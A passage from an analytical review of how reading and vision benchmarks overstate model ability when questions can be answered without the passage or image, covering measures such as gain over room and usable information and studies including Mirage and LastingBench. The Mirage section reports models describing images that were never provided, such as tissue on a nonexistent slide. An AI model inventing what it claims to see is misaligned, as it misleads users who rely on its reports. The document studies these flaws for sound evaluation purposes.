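The passage matters most to B and least to C when measured by the difference or by Tuinman's index. But C ranks first by gain over room, because it could have improved by only 20 points and improved by 15.

The difference and Tuinman's index can also rank two models in opposite orders. If a weaker model scored 60% with the passage and 36% without it, its difference of 24 points would be smaller than A's, but its index of 0.40 would be higher.

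The right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know. For judging the benchmark, the difference and Tuinman's index are more useful, because they show that C's 95% is mostly not evidence of reading. Gain over room is more useful for choosing a model to answer questions about a company's private documents, where general knowledge will help much less. B's advantage over A would not help with that choice, because it is only 0.03 and A's 0.60 has a margin of about 0.05. C's figure is based on only 200 items, so each additional correct answer with the passage raises it by 0.005, more than twice as much as it would for A.

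All of these measures use no-passage accuracy, so any error in measuring it affects them too. If another prompt raised A's no-passage accuracy from 55% to 65%, its difference would fall to 17 points and its gain over room to 0.49, even though its reading had not changed.

### Two routes to a right answer

Under certain assumptions, gain over room estimates how often a model can find an answer by reading. Suppose a model can reach a right answer in two ways. It can answer without the passage, through knowledge, clues or luck, which works on a share of items equal to *none*. It can also read the passage, which works on an unknown share, *r*.

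With the passage, the model can use either route, so it gets an item wrong only if both fail. If success by one route is unrelated to success by the other, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances of failing:

1 − full = (1 − none) × (1 − r)

Solving for *r* gives gain over room:

r = (full − none) / (1 − none)

With the passage, A gets 18% of items wrong. The route without reading fails on 45%, so reading must fail on 18/45, or 40%, of the items and succeed on the other 60%.

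Psychologists use the same formula to study how people judge causes. Cheng (1997) proposed that people don't just notice that two things occur together, but estimate the power of one to produce the other. In the simple case, this *causal power* is the increase in the probability of the effect when the cause is present, divided by the probability that the effect doesn't occur when the cause is absent. *Four Psychological Asymmetries in Causal Reasoning* (2021) lists the formula's assumptions, including that the causes act independently and that background causes can produce the effect but not prevent it. People adopt these two assumptions as working hypotheses and drop them when they notice evidence against them. A researcher should likewise treat the independence of the two routes as a working hypothesis, since they may not be independent for several reasons.

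Items that are easy to answer without the passage may also be easy to answer by reading it. Suppose half of a test covers familiar subjects, where a model succeeds 90% of the time by each route. The other half covers unfamiliar subjects, where it succeeds 20% of the time without reading and 30% by reading. Reading therefore works on 60% of all items. The model gets 55% right without the passages, as A does, and 71.5% with them. The formula gives a gain over room of 0.37, well below the true 0.60.

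The error arises because reading visibly affects only the items that the model would otherwise get wrong. A got 490 items right in both conditions, and we can't tell from its scores whether it would have found those answers by reading. The formula assumes that A reads those items as successfully as the others. In the example, the items A gets wrong without the passage are mostly unfamiliar ones, which it reads badly.

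The error can also go the other way. Test writers may ask about details that are impossible to guess but easy to find in the passage, such as the number of hives that Marta wrapped. If the other questions are easy to guess but hard to work out from the text, answering the detail questions correctly will make a model look like a better reader than it is.

The formula also requires that the passage never turns a right answer into a wrong one, but A got 60 items right only without the passage. Those are 11% of the 550 items it got right without the passage. With the passage, A corrected 330 of its 450 wrong answers, or 73%. Gain over room combines the gains and losses into a net figure, (330 − 60)/450.

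Some of the 60 losses may be due to chance, since A could have guessed right without the passage and wrong with it. Running the same condition twice shows how many answers change by chance alone. If about 60 right answers become wrong between two identical runs without the passage, the losses are not evidence that the passage did harm.

Finally, the passage may change how well a model answers by means other than reading it. A familiar passage can help a model recall facts it couldn't recall from the question alone, as Wu and colleagues' experiments with edited Wikipedia text suggest. The formula counts this help as reading. An instruction to use only the passage can have the opposite effect by stopping a model from giving answers it knows. This lowers full-input accuracy, which reduces gain over room and makes the model's reading look worse.

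### What the two totals can establish

If a paper reports only that A scored 82% and 55%, readers can work out the smallest and largest possible number of items that A got right only with the passage, but not the exact number.

A got 82% of the items right with the passage and 55% without it. At most 55% were right in both conditions, so A got at least 27% right only with the passage. That share can be at most 45%, because A missed only 45% of the items without the passage. The full table shows that the true figure is 33%.

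Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived bounds of this kind for causes in general, such as a treatment that may have made the difference to a patient's recovery. They call the bounded quantity the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*. Here it is the share of items that a model gets right with the passage and would get wrong without it. The bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower bounds follow from the data without further assumptions.

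Tian and Pearl also show that the range narrows when researchers combine an experiment with observations of people who chose whether to take a treatment. That doesn't help here, because a model doesn't choose whether it gets the passage.

The measures already described are the smallest possible values. The difference of 27 points is the smallest possible share of all items that A got right only with the passage. Dividing it by the 82% of items A got right with the passage gives Tuinman's index, and dividing it by the 45% A got wrong without the passage gives gain over room.

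| Quantity | Smallest possible | Actual | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all items that A got right only with the passage | 27% | 33% | 45% |
| Share of A's correct answers with the passage that it missed without it | 33% | 40% | 55% |
| Share of A's errors without the passage that it corrected with it | 60% | 73% | 100% |

So even if the two routes are not independent, each of the three measures is the least that the passage can have contributed to A's results, in the sense given by its row. In causal research, the last two quantities are called the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency (*Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation*, 2026).

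The limits are also useful for comparing models. B got between 38% and 60% of items right only with the passage, and C got between 15% and 20%. C must have fewer of these items than A or B, but the limits don't show whether A or B has more. The limits are unnecessary if the developers publish each model's answer to each item with and without the passage.

### Changes in a model's confidence

Accuracy changes only when a model chooses a different answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to an item a probability of 0.5 without the passage and 0.9 with it, and that this answer is the most probable option both times. The model gets the item right in both conditions, so the item adds nothing to the difference in accuracy, even though the passage made the model much more certain.

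Researchers can measure this change in bits, where one bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability:

information from the passage = log₂(probability with) − log₂(probability without)

If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is 0.85 bits. Going from a blind guess among four options to certainty, or from 0.25 to 1, is a gain of 2 bits. A model might give the correct answer to Marta's straw question a probability of 0.90 without the passage and 0.99 with it, a gain of 0.14 bits. If the probability it gives to the correct number of hives rises from 0.25 to 0.99, the gain is 1.99 bits. The model would probably get both questions right with the passage, but the passage contributes about fourteen times as much information to the second.

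The idea comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020). In ordinary information theory, encrypting a text removes none of its information, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a reader without the key can't use that information. The paper defines *usable information* as what a given kind of model can extract, so the same passage can contain more usable information for one model than for another.

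Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) introduced the version for single items in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They train one copy of a model with the input and another with an empty input, then compare the probabilities the two copies give the correct answer on held-out items. The average over all items estimates the usable information in the dataset. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts the measure to models that get their instructions and examples in a prompt.

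To isolate the passage's contribution, a researcher has to compare the complete item with the question and options alone. Comparing the complete item with an empty input would measure what the question, options and passage contribute together. The passage's contribution is a case of *conditional* usable information, which is what one part of the input adds to what another part already provides.

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses conditional information to test datasets for artifacts. A dataset passes the paper's "insufficiency test" if the full input adds more than 0.01 bits of information to what a chosen feature provides. If that feature were the question and options, a reading test would fail when its passages added almost nothing.

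Whether a test passes can depend on the threshold. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, Zhang and colleagues found 0.649 bits of usable information in the whole text and 0.563 bits in a list of offensive words, so the rest of the text added 0.086 bits. The dataset passed at a threshold of 0.01 bits and failed at 0.1. A test whose passages add 0.02 bits per item would also pass at the lower threshold, though hardly anyone would call it passage-dependent. The number of bits is therefore more informative than whether a test passed.

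The measure is negative for an item when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability with the input than without it. The model may still get the item right. Some of the lowest values Ethayarajh and colleagues found were for mislabeled items, so a strongly negative value is a good reason to check the answer key.

An average in bits can be much less stable than an accuracy. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.5 to 0.001 on one item, the loss of 9 bits cancels the gain from ten items where it rose from 0.5 to 0.9. A model's confidence can also change with little effect on its answers. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models for too long, usable information fell substantially while accuracy declined only slightly, because the models became less certain of the right answers before they began to choose wrong ones.

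An item's value carries over to other models better on some datasets than on others. On SNLI, the sentence pairs based on photo captions, the values from different models had correlations above 0.80. On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65.

A researcher who doesn't have access to a model's probabilities can estimate them by asking each question many times. This is also necessary when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probability of its answer depends on what it has just written. If the model never gives the correct answer in 20 attempts, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Adding a small number to every count fixes this, but the result then depends on which number is added. With few attempts per question, the difference between the shares of correct answers with and without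 the passage is more reliable.

### Items that require more than the passage

People who design tests sometimes want to know how much of an item's difficulty comes from its passage. *Item response theory* is a family of models that predict a person's chance of a correct answer from their ability and the item's difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the formula is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

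Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is 50% if the two are equal and 73% if ability is one unit higher.

Kim, Bolt and Wollack (2021), in *Noncompensatory MIRT For Passage-Based Tests*, multiply two of these terms:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₚ − bₚ))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₉ − b₉)))

The terms marked *p* cover getting the necessary information from the passage, and those marked *9* cover everything else the item requires. To find the main idea of a passage, for example, a student has to understand the passage and know what a main idea is. If a student has a 60% chance of understanding the passage and a 90% chance of managing the rest, their chance of answering correctly is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%.

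The model is *noncompensatory*, meaning that strength in one component can't make up for failure in the other. The result can never be higher than the lower of the two chances. Most models for tests with several questions per passage are compensatory. They add the abilities together, so knowing a lot about a passage's subject can make up for weak reading.

*Psychometric Modeling Approaches for Understanding Item Response Process* (Kim, 2022) applied the model to 2,500 students' answers on a university placement test with 36 questions about eight passages. The passage component tended to be harder for questions about main ideas and inferences than for questions about vocabulary and rhetorical strategy. A compensatory model fit the answers slightly better, but the noncompensatory one did better on a criterion that penalises complexity.

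Kim calls the second component "passage-independent", which is easy to confuse with passage-independent answerability. A student must succeed at both this component and the passage, but can use a giveaway instead of the passage. The component therefore lowers the chance of a correct answer, while a giveaway raises it. This example, which leaves out lucky guesses, shows both effects for a student with a 60% chance of managing the passage.

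| Item | Chance with the passage | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Also requires something with a 90% chance of success | 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% | 0% |
| Has a giveaway with a 90% chance of success | 1 − (0.4 × 0.1) = 96% | 90% |

In the Guangdong exam that Liang studied, main idea and vocabulary questions were the least passage-dependent types by Tuinman's index. Kim's results for vocabulary fit this, but the results for main ideas seem to conflict with it. Differences between the tests and students may explain the conflict, but a main idea question can also be both hard to answer by reading the passage and easy to guess from the other questions.

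Kim's model can't detect this, because all the students had the passages. The item about why Marta used straw and the one about how many hives she wrapped would both look easy, and only a run without the passage would separate them. The model also needs many test-takers. In simulations with 1,000 people and four items per passage, the estimated differences between the two difficulties correlated at 0.66 with the true ones. With 2,500 people and six items per passage, the correlation was 0.97. A school exam can have that many candidates, but few benchmarks have results from 1,000 models that differ enough to count as separate test-takers.

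Additional requirements, such as understanding the question, can also distort some of the simpler measures. Suppose a giveaway works on 50% of items and reading the passage works on 60%, independently of each other. A model that understands every question scores 80% with the passage and 50% without it. A second model is just as good at using giveaways and the passage, but it misunderstands a fifth of the questions and gets those wrong either way, so it scores 64% and 40%. Tuinman's index is 0.375 for both models because the misunderstood questions reduce both accuracies in the same proportion. Gain over room falls from 0.60 to 0.40, which makes the second model look worse at finding answers in the passage, although it is only worse at understanding the questions.

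## How much benchmark scores owe to answers found without the material

When models can answer questions without the material, a benchmark's scores can be too high, hide real differences between models, or rank models in the wrong order. Each of these problems can occur without the others. Researchers have good evidence that scores are too high, some evidence that differences are hidden, and surprisingly little evidence that rankings change.

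### Questions about long documents

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, looked for answers from memory in four sets of questions about long documents. 2WikiMQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue require facts from several documents, while MultiFieldQA-en uses one document per question. The researchers treated any of three results as a sign that a model was relying on memory:

1. The model answers correctly when they remove the documents.
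2. The model has the documents but answers wrongly when they reword the question without changing its meaning.
3. The model has the documents and still gives the original answer after they change the question so that this answer should be wrong.

Each pair of figures in this table shows the score without the documents, followed by the score with them.

| Model | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
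| GPT-4o | 35% / 72% | 41% / 69% | 27% / 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% / 72% | 39% / 72% | 17% / 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% / 67% | 37% / 68% | 13% / 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23% / 60% | 37% / 60% | 14% / 36% |
| Phi-4 | 35% / 63% | 27% / 57% | 12% / 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% / 83% | 26% / 64% | 12% / 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% / 83% | 28% / 64% | 7% / 28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28% / 61% | 27% / 65% | 10% / 34% |
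| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% / 49% | 26% / 60% | 9% / 23% |

The models wrote their own answers, so luck explains little of these scores. A model can answer correctly just by knowing the facts, so the scores don't show that the models had memorised the test items. Without documents, the models score lowest on MuSiQue. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because the other two sets are older, so models are more likely to have seen them in training, and because each MuSiQue question links several simpler ones.

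The other two tests are harder to interpret. When the researchers changed HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals, DeepSeek-V3 still gave the old answer 13% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 40%. This could be memory, but a model that read the documents and overlooked the change in the question would make the same mistake. Rewording the 2WikiMQA questions lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 83% to 50% but raised Phi-4's from 63% to 80%. Memory of the original wording can't explain an increase, so rewording must affect scores in other ways too.

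Fang and colleagues then ran all three tests with DeepSeek-R1 and flagged 81% of the questions in 2WikiMQA, 77% in MultiFieldQA-en, 71% in HotpotQA and 61% in MuSiQue. These figures almost certainly overstate how much models rely on memory. One bad result was enough to flag a question, and the published procedure counts a wrong answer to the reworded version without checking that the model could answer the original. It therefore also flags questions that are too hard for the model. Difficulty probably accounts for many of the MuSiQue flags, since most of the models in the table got fewer than half of those questions right even with the documents.

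Prior knowledge also helps models when they are given the document. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B short factual questions without any documents, and kept 300 questions for each model on which its answer never varied. They then gave the model a document that either agreed with that answer or contradicted it, and added varying amounts of irrelevant text to test the effect of length.

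Both models did better when the document agreed with what they had already learned. The gap widened as the text got longer, and the largest was 10 points, for Llama. In longer texts, Llama also gave its learned answer more often when the document contradicted it. Both models are small and fairly old. Still, most benchmark documents are true and many are well known, so they tend to agree with what models have learned. A model reading a company's price list for this week will probably do somewhat worse than its benchmark score suggests, especially if last year's prices are widely available online.

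### The Mirage study

The most striking results come from benchmarks with images. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six of them. VQA-RAD covers radiology, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM covers general medicine. MMMU-Pro and Video-MMMU cover academic subjects, and Video-MME covers videos of many kinds. For the runs without images, the researchers kept the original prompts, including the instruction to answer from an image.

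On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

The models often wrote as though they could see the missing image. Most did so 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt told them to rely on the visual evidence, as benchmark prompts commonly do. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide that didn't exist, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

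The prompts also named the benchmark. In a side experiment, naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks the researchers tried. A model can't tell what is in a particular picture from the benchmark's name, so Gemini had probably learned something about those benchmarks or their questions in training.

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of prompting GPT-5.1 without images. In the first, they didn't mention that the image was missing. In the second, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, with reasons. GPT-5.1 scored lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried, MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Within MMMU-Pro, its score was lower with the second prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2.

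The researchers think a model answering as if it had the image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but they tested only one model, and a model told to guess may answer less carefully. Whatever the cause, developers who look for bad questions by asking a model to guess will miss some. The creators of MicroVQA used this method to remove questions with giveaways, but GPT-5.1 still answered 44% of the benchmark correctly without the images. Random guessing among five options would give about 20%.

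The first section described a text-only model that beat radiologists and the leading image-capable models at questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues made it by training a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 of ReXVQA's questions and answers. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The comparison reflects less badly on the radiologists than it may seem to, because the model that outscored them without seeing the X-rays had trained on 100,000 answered questions from the same source, and they hadn't. It learned which answers tend to be correct in ReXVQA, which doesn't help with a patient. The result is still a serious problem for the benchmark, because outscoring radiologists on it doesn't show that a model can read an X-ray at all. But the result doesn't show that the leading models got their scores this way, since a model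 without that training may need the X-ray for questions that this one could answer without it.

### What the Mirage study doesn't show

Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found signs in models' internal activity of answers reached without the images, even when the images were present, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to runs without them. But we can't tell from the Mirage study how often this happens.

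The 70% to 80% figure also includes lucky guesses. On MME, a set of yes/no questions about images, *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports an accuracy of 92% with the images and 54% without them. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a mirage score of 0.59, which overstates how much the model could do without the images, because random guessing would get 50%. After correcting for guessing, the accuracies are 84% and 8% and the ratio is about 0.10, so nearly all of the model's performance above chance depended on the images.

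This measure makes weak models look even worse. If a model gets 60% of yes/no questions right with the images and 50% without them, its mirage score is 0.83, even though it can't answer any of the questions from the text and is only guessing. All 430 VQA-RAD questions in the Mirage study are yes/no, which helps raise the average score for medical benchmarks.

Asadi and colleagues published enough figures to calculate corrected ratios for three of the models and three of the benchmarks. Guessing would give a score of 25% on MMMU-Pro and 20% on the other two.

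| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
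| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The corrected ratios are between 0.25 and 0.64. That is still a serious flaw, but the images still matter a good deal. The table also contradicts one of the study's main claims, that every model got more points without the images than the images added. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro got 32 points without the images, and the images added 37. The images also added more points than it got without them on MedXpertQA-MM. These figures come from a later step of the study, so they may be from a different run.

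### Results on other models and benchmarks

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 4,751 questions from ten image and video benchmarks. For 46% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer without the image.

Counting a question as answerable if any one of several models gets it right makes lucky guesses a much bigger problem. If *M* models guess at random among *N* options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*M*, which is 76% for five models and four options. The multiple-choice questions in Ahmed and colleagues' study had between two and ten options, and random guessing would have produced at least one correct answer on 70% of them. The actual figure was 61%, lower partly because the models didn't always answer. GPT-5.5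 returned an empty response to 79% of all the questions when it had no image.

The open-ended questions are more informative, because their answers are hard to guess by luck. Excluding yes/no questions, the published totals imply that at least one model answered about 17% of them correctly without the image. The gain from seeing the images ranged from 1 percentage point in one of the ten subject areas to 77 in another.

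So we can infer little about a seventh benchmark from an average over six, like the one in the Mirage study. Researchers also don't always check every model they test. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports scores for both open and commercial models, but its researchers ran only the six open ones without images, partly because of the cost of running the others.

### How real differences disappear

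Suppose one model finds the answer in the passage 60% of the time and another 80% of the time. If every question requires the passage, they score 60% and 80%. If both can answer 70% of the questions without it, they score 88% and 94%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 6, and someone choosing between the models might reasonably decide it's too small to matter.

If the developers published every answer, people could compare the two models on only the questions that require the passage.

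The clearest real example is *DatBench* (DatologyAI, 2026), which tested 27 models with between 1 and 10 billion parameters. The models could answer more than 70% of its general questions about images without seeing the image. One question asks what colour a toilet is, and the answer is white. Scores ranged from 65% to 80% on the original questions, and from 10% to 65% after DatologyAI removed the questions that models could answer without the image and selected from the rest.

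Removing the blind questions accounts for only part of that extra spread, because DatologyAI also deliberately chose questions that strong models get right and weak models get wrong, which would widen the range on any test. The results for different skills are easier to interpret. Images added 60 points to the average score on counting questions but only 13 on mathematics questions, so a model that is much better at interpreting images would stand out on the counting questions but might not on the mathematics ones.

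Two models can also have nearly the same score for different reasons. In the table above, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are less than half a point apart on MedXpertQA-MM with the images. But the images added 22 points to GPT-5.1's score and 17 to Gemini's, because Gemini answered more questions correctly without them.

A benchmark that mixes questions answered in the text with questions that require the model's own knowledge could show no change even if the model had become better at reading. Fu and colleagues tested STRING, a technique that changes how a model keeps track of word positions to help it use long texts. It improved results on HotpotQA questions whose answers were in the text. But it made results worse when the text was related but unhelpful and the model had to use its own knowledge, apparently because models searched the text for an answer that wasn't there.

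A model can appear to have learned to see better when it has mostly learned patterns in the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made with the same templates as VSI-Bench, a benchmark about rooms. Over half of the benchmark's counting answers are "2". After training, the model's score rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. Its score without the videos rose by 18.8 points. The first result alone would have looked like a big advance in spatial understanding.

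Some benchmarks still show differences in how well models use the material. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 49% and 60% without the images and between 57% and 94% with them. Their scores varied much more with the images, so most of the differences in their ordinary scores must come from how well they use images.

### Whether rankings change

One model can outrank another that reads better if it gains sufficiently more from answers found without the material. Asadi and colleagues looked for this by removing every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. The order of the models changed on two of three benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that answers found without the images had distorted the original rankings.

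Their numbers don't support this very well. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. On MedXpertQA-MM, they were 0.4 points apart before the change and 2 points apart after it, on 514 questions, so the swap could easily be luck. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from 8 points ahead to 1 point behind. That is a real change, but the 8-point lead didn't come from guessing, because Gemini had answered more questions without the images (858 against 829).

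The accuracies before and after the removal imply that GPT-5.1 got about 1,028 of the removed questions right with the images, and Gemini about 885. So images had helped GPT-5.1 a great deal on questions that the researchers removed for not needing them. The original ranking may well have been the better guide to which model makes good use of images.

Fang and colleagues changed the documents instead of removing questions. They had a model find the passage containing the answer and rewrite it to give a different answer, so that a model relying on memory would be wrong. For one question, the answer changed from Dubai to Mars. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o fell from 69% to 45% and DeepSeek-V3 from 72% to 42%. Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 54% to 48%, which moved it from tenth place out of eleven to first.

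That change is less remarkable because it depends on how the answers were marked. Fang and colleagues call these scores "exact match", but they also report F1, which gives partial credit. An answer that matches exactly always gets full credit on F1, so a true exact-match average can't be higher than the F1 average. Yet Llama-3.1-8B's reported exact-match score is 54%, and its F1 score is 32%. The exact-match rule probably also accepted long responses that contained the right answer somewhere. By F1, Llama ranked last before the rewriting and second to last after it.

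Losing memorised answers doesn't fully explain the fall in scores either. A model may understand a document that says something is on Mars but trust its own knowledge instead. The researchers also tried replacing the answer with a random alternative, rather than one chosen to contradict models' knowledge as strongly as possible. GPT-4o scored 49% on that version, so most of its fall didn't depend on the strongest contradictions.

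Seven of the eleven models scored between 60% and 72% on the original HotpotQA questions, and between 41% and 45% on the rewritten ones. Their original ranking may have depended more on prior knowledge than on reading comprehension.

*DatBench* found that removing questions left the order of models largely intact. This is limited evidence, because its models ranged from very small to fairly small, and the larger ones tended to score higher on almost any set of questions. Rankings are most likely to change among models of similar ability, where they also matter most to someone choosing a model. Nobody has yet shown convincingly how often such changes happen.

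### Why the inflation grows

A benchmark can become less informative even if its text stays the same. Suppose every version of a model finds the answer in the passage 60% of the time, but the share of questions it can answer without the passage rises from 30% in the first version to 60% in a later one. If success by one route is independent of success by the other, the total score rises from 72% to 84%, entirely because the later version knows more.

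Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave models the questions and options from three video benchmarks without the videos. They found signs that scores on these benchmarks come partly from questions models can answer without the video.

| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
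| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7% | 44.3% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |

The newer model did better in every pair, though sometimes only slightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40% to 60% of such questions from the text alone, but this range again includes lucky guesses. Correcting for guessing lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's text-only score on VideoMME from 58% to 44%, and GPT-5's from 48% to 31%.

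They also found that the extra points from watching the video often stayed the same or fell in larger and newer models, and suggested that some models may be getting worse at using video. But the gain can shrink even when a model uses the material just as well, as the imaginary model above shows. The passage adds 42 points to the first version's score and 24 to the later version's, although both versions read equally well. The later version gains less because it already knows more of the answers without the passage.

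Later models can answer more questions without the material partly because they know more, but also because they reason better. One question asks where someone is pouring cooking oil, and the options include the sink, the floor and the wok, so a model can infer that the wok is the likely answer. Later models are also more likely to have seen a public benchmark's questions in training.

Removing the easy questions before publication helps for a while. VideoMME excluded questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video, and MMMU-Pro excluded questions that text-only models could answer. Both benchmarks now have many such questions again because models have improved.

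Ahmed and colleagues explain why training doesn't correct the problem by itself. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability. If the answer is already fairly easy to predict from the question, using the image raises that probability only a little, so training does little to teach the model to use it. Models can predict many answers this way because they usually learn a great deal from text before training on images. Training examples also nearly always include the right image, so the model never learns what to do without one.

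Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini could answer 31% of a popular set of video and image training questions without seeing the videos or images. When they trained a smaller model on only the other 69%, it scored up to 6.2 points higher than when they trained it on the whole set.

Score inflation doesn't grow with model size on every benchmark. Brown and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA-OneVision with language components of different sizes. On MMMU's college-level questions, a larger language component raised the score by more than adding the images did. VSI-Bench asks about details that general knowledge doesn't supply, such as how many chairs are in a particular room, and there a larger language component made almost no difference to the score without the videos.

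Newer models don't always score higher without the material. Gemini 3 Pro got fewer questions right without images than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three benchmarks in the Mirage table, though it did much better with them. It is unlikely to have known less, but it may have said more often that it couldn't see an image. GPT-5.5's many empty responses may have a similar explanation. If a new model scores lower without the material than an older one did, the first thing to check is how often it declined to answer.

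## Finding out whether a model used the passage or a giveaway

If a model answers a question correctly both with and without the passage, it is tempting to conclude that it ignored the passage when it had it. The argument has three steps:

1. The model gets the item right without the passage.
2. It therefore has a way of reaching the answer without reading, such as knowledge, memory or a clue in the wording.
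3. It reaches the answer in the same way when it has the passage.

Apart from lucky guesses, step 2 follows from step 1. Step 3 doesn't follow, because a model that can reach an answer in two ways may use either or both. Srikanth and Rudinger compare the model to a person learning a task from flawed examples. If the teacher hides part of each example, the learner has to rely on giveaways, but a learner who sees the whole example may still learn to do the task properly.

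The argument is even weaker when the evidence comes from a classifier trained on partial inputs, since that is a different model from the one being tested. Removing the passage from the same model's prompt doesn't settle the question either. Elazar and colleagues point out that a prompt with a missing part may be unlike anything in the model's training, so the model may behave differently for that reason alone.

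This objection is a defense of the model but not of the test, because a correct answer that a model could have given without reading the passage is still poor evidence that it read the passage. But someone who wants to use a model on their own documents needs to know how it behaves when it has those documents.

The best evidence comes from items on which the passage and the giveaway lead to different answers. If the passage says that Marta wrapped her hives in straw to keep the bees warm, a model could get that answer from the passage or from common sense, so a correct answer doesn't show which one it used. If an editor changes the passage to give a different reason, the model's answer can show this. Editing items this way takes some work, and it helps to identify the giveaway first.

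### Answering from the options alone

In a choices-only run, a model has to pick from the answer options without seeing the question or the passage. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four language models this way on three sets of questions in *Artifacts or Abduction*. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

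The researchers couldn't fully explain the extra accuracy. They found no evidence that memorizing the items explained it by itself. Some options are more likely to be correct than others whatever the question is, but that didn't account for all of it. The models could sometimes work out the missing question from the options, which also explained only part of it.

Many newer models reason in writing before they answer, so researchers can examine the reasoning as well as the answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, which cover school, college and graduate subjects. The models answered both with the questions and with only the options, and both with and without reasoning first. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the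 questions, and in 15 when they had only the options. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only accuracy just slightly.

On SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning scored nearly as well with only the answer options as with both the questions and the options, so much of their ordinary score may have come from the options. Having the question made a noticeably larger difference when the same models reasoned first. How much a model uses the question can depend on how the evaluator runs it, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

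One of the researchers also sorted 180 explanations by strategy. Models had written them when answering ARC questions from the choices alone. Some explanations relied on superficial cues. In one, the model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for properties that several options shared, or guessed the missing question. Explanations that relied on superficial cues led to wrong answers more often. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% if its answer was wrong.

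A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so the researchers tested the explanations. GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its explanation more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted obvious cues, such as duplicate options, the explanations mentioned them. The explanations are therefore worth reading, although they could still omit subtler cues.

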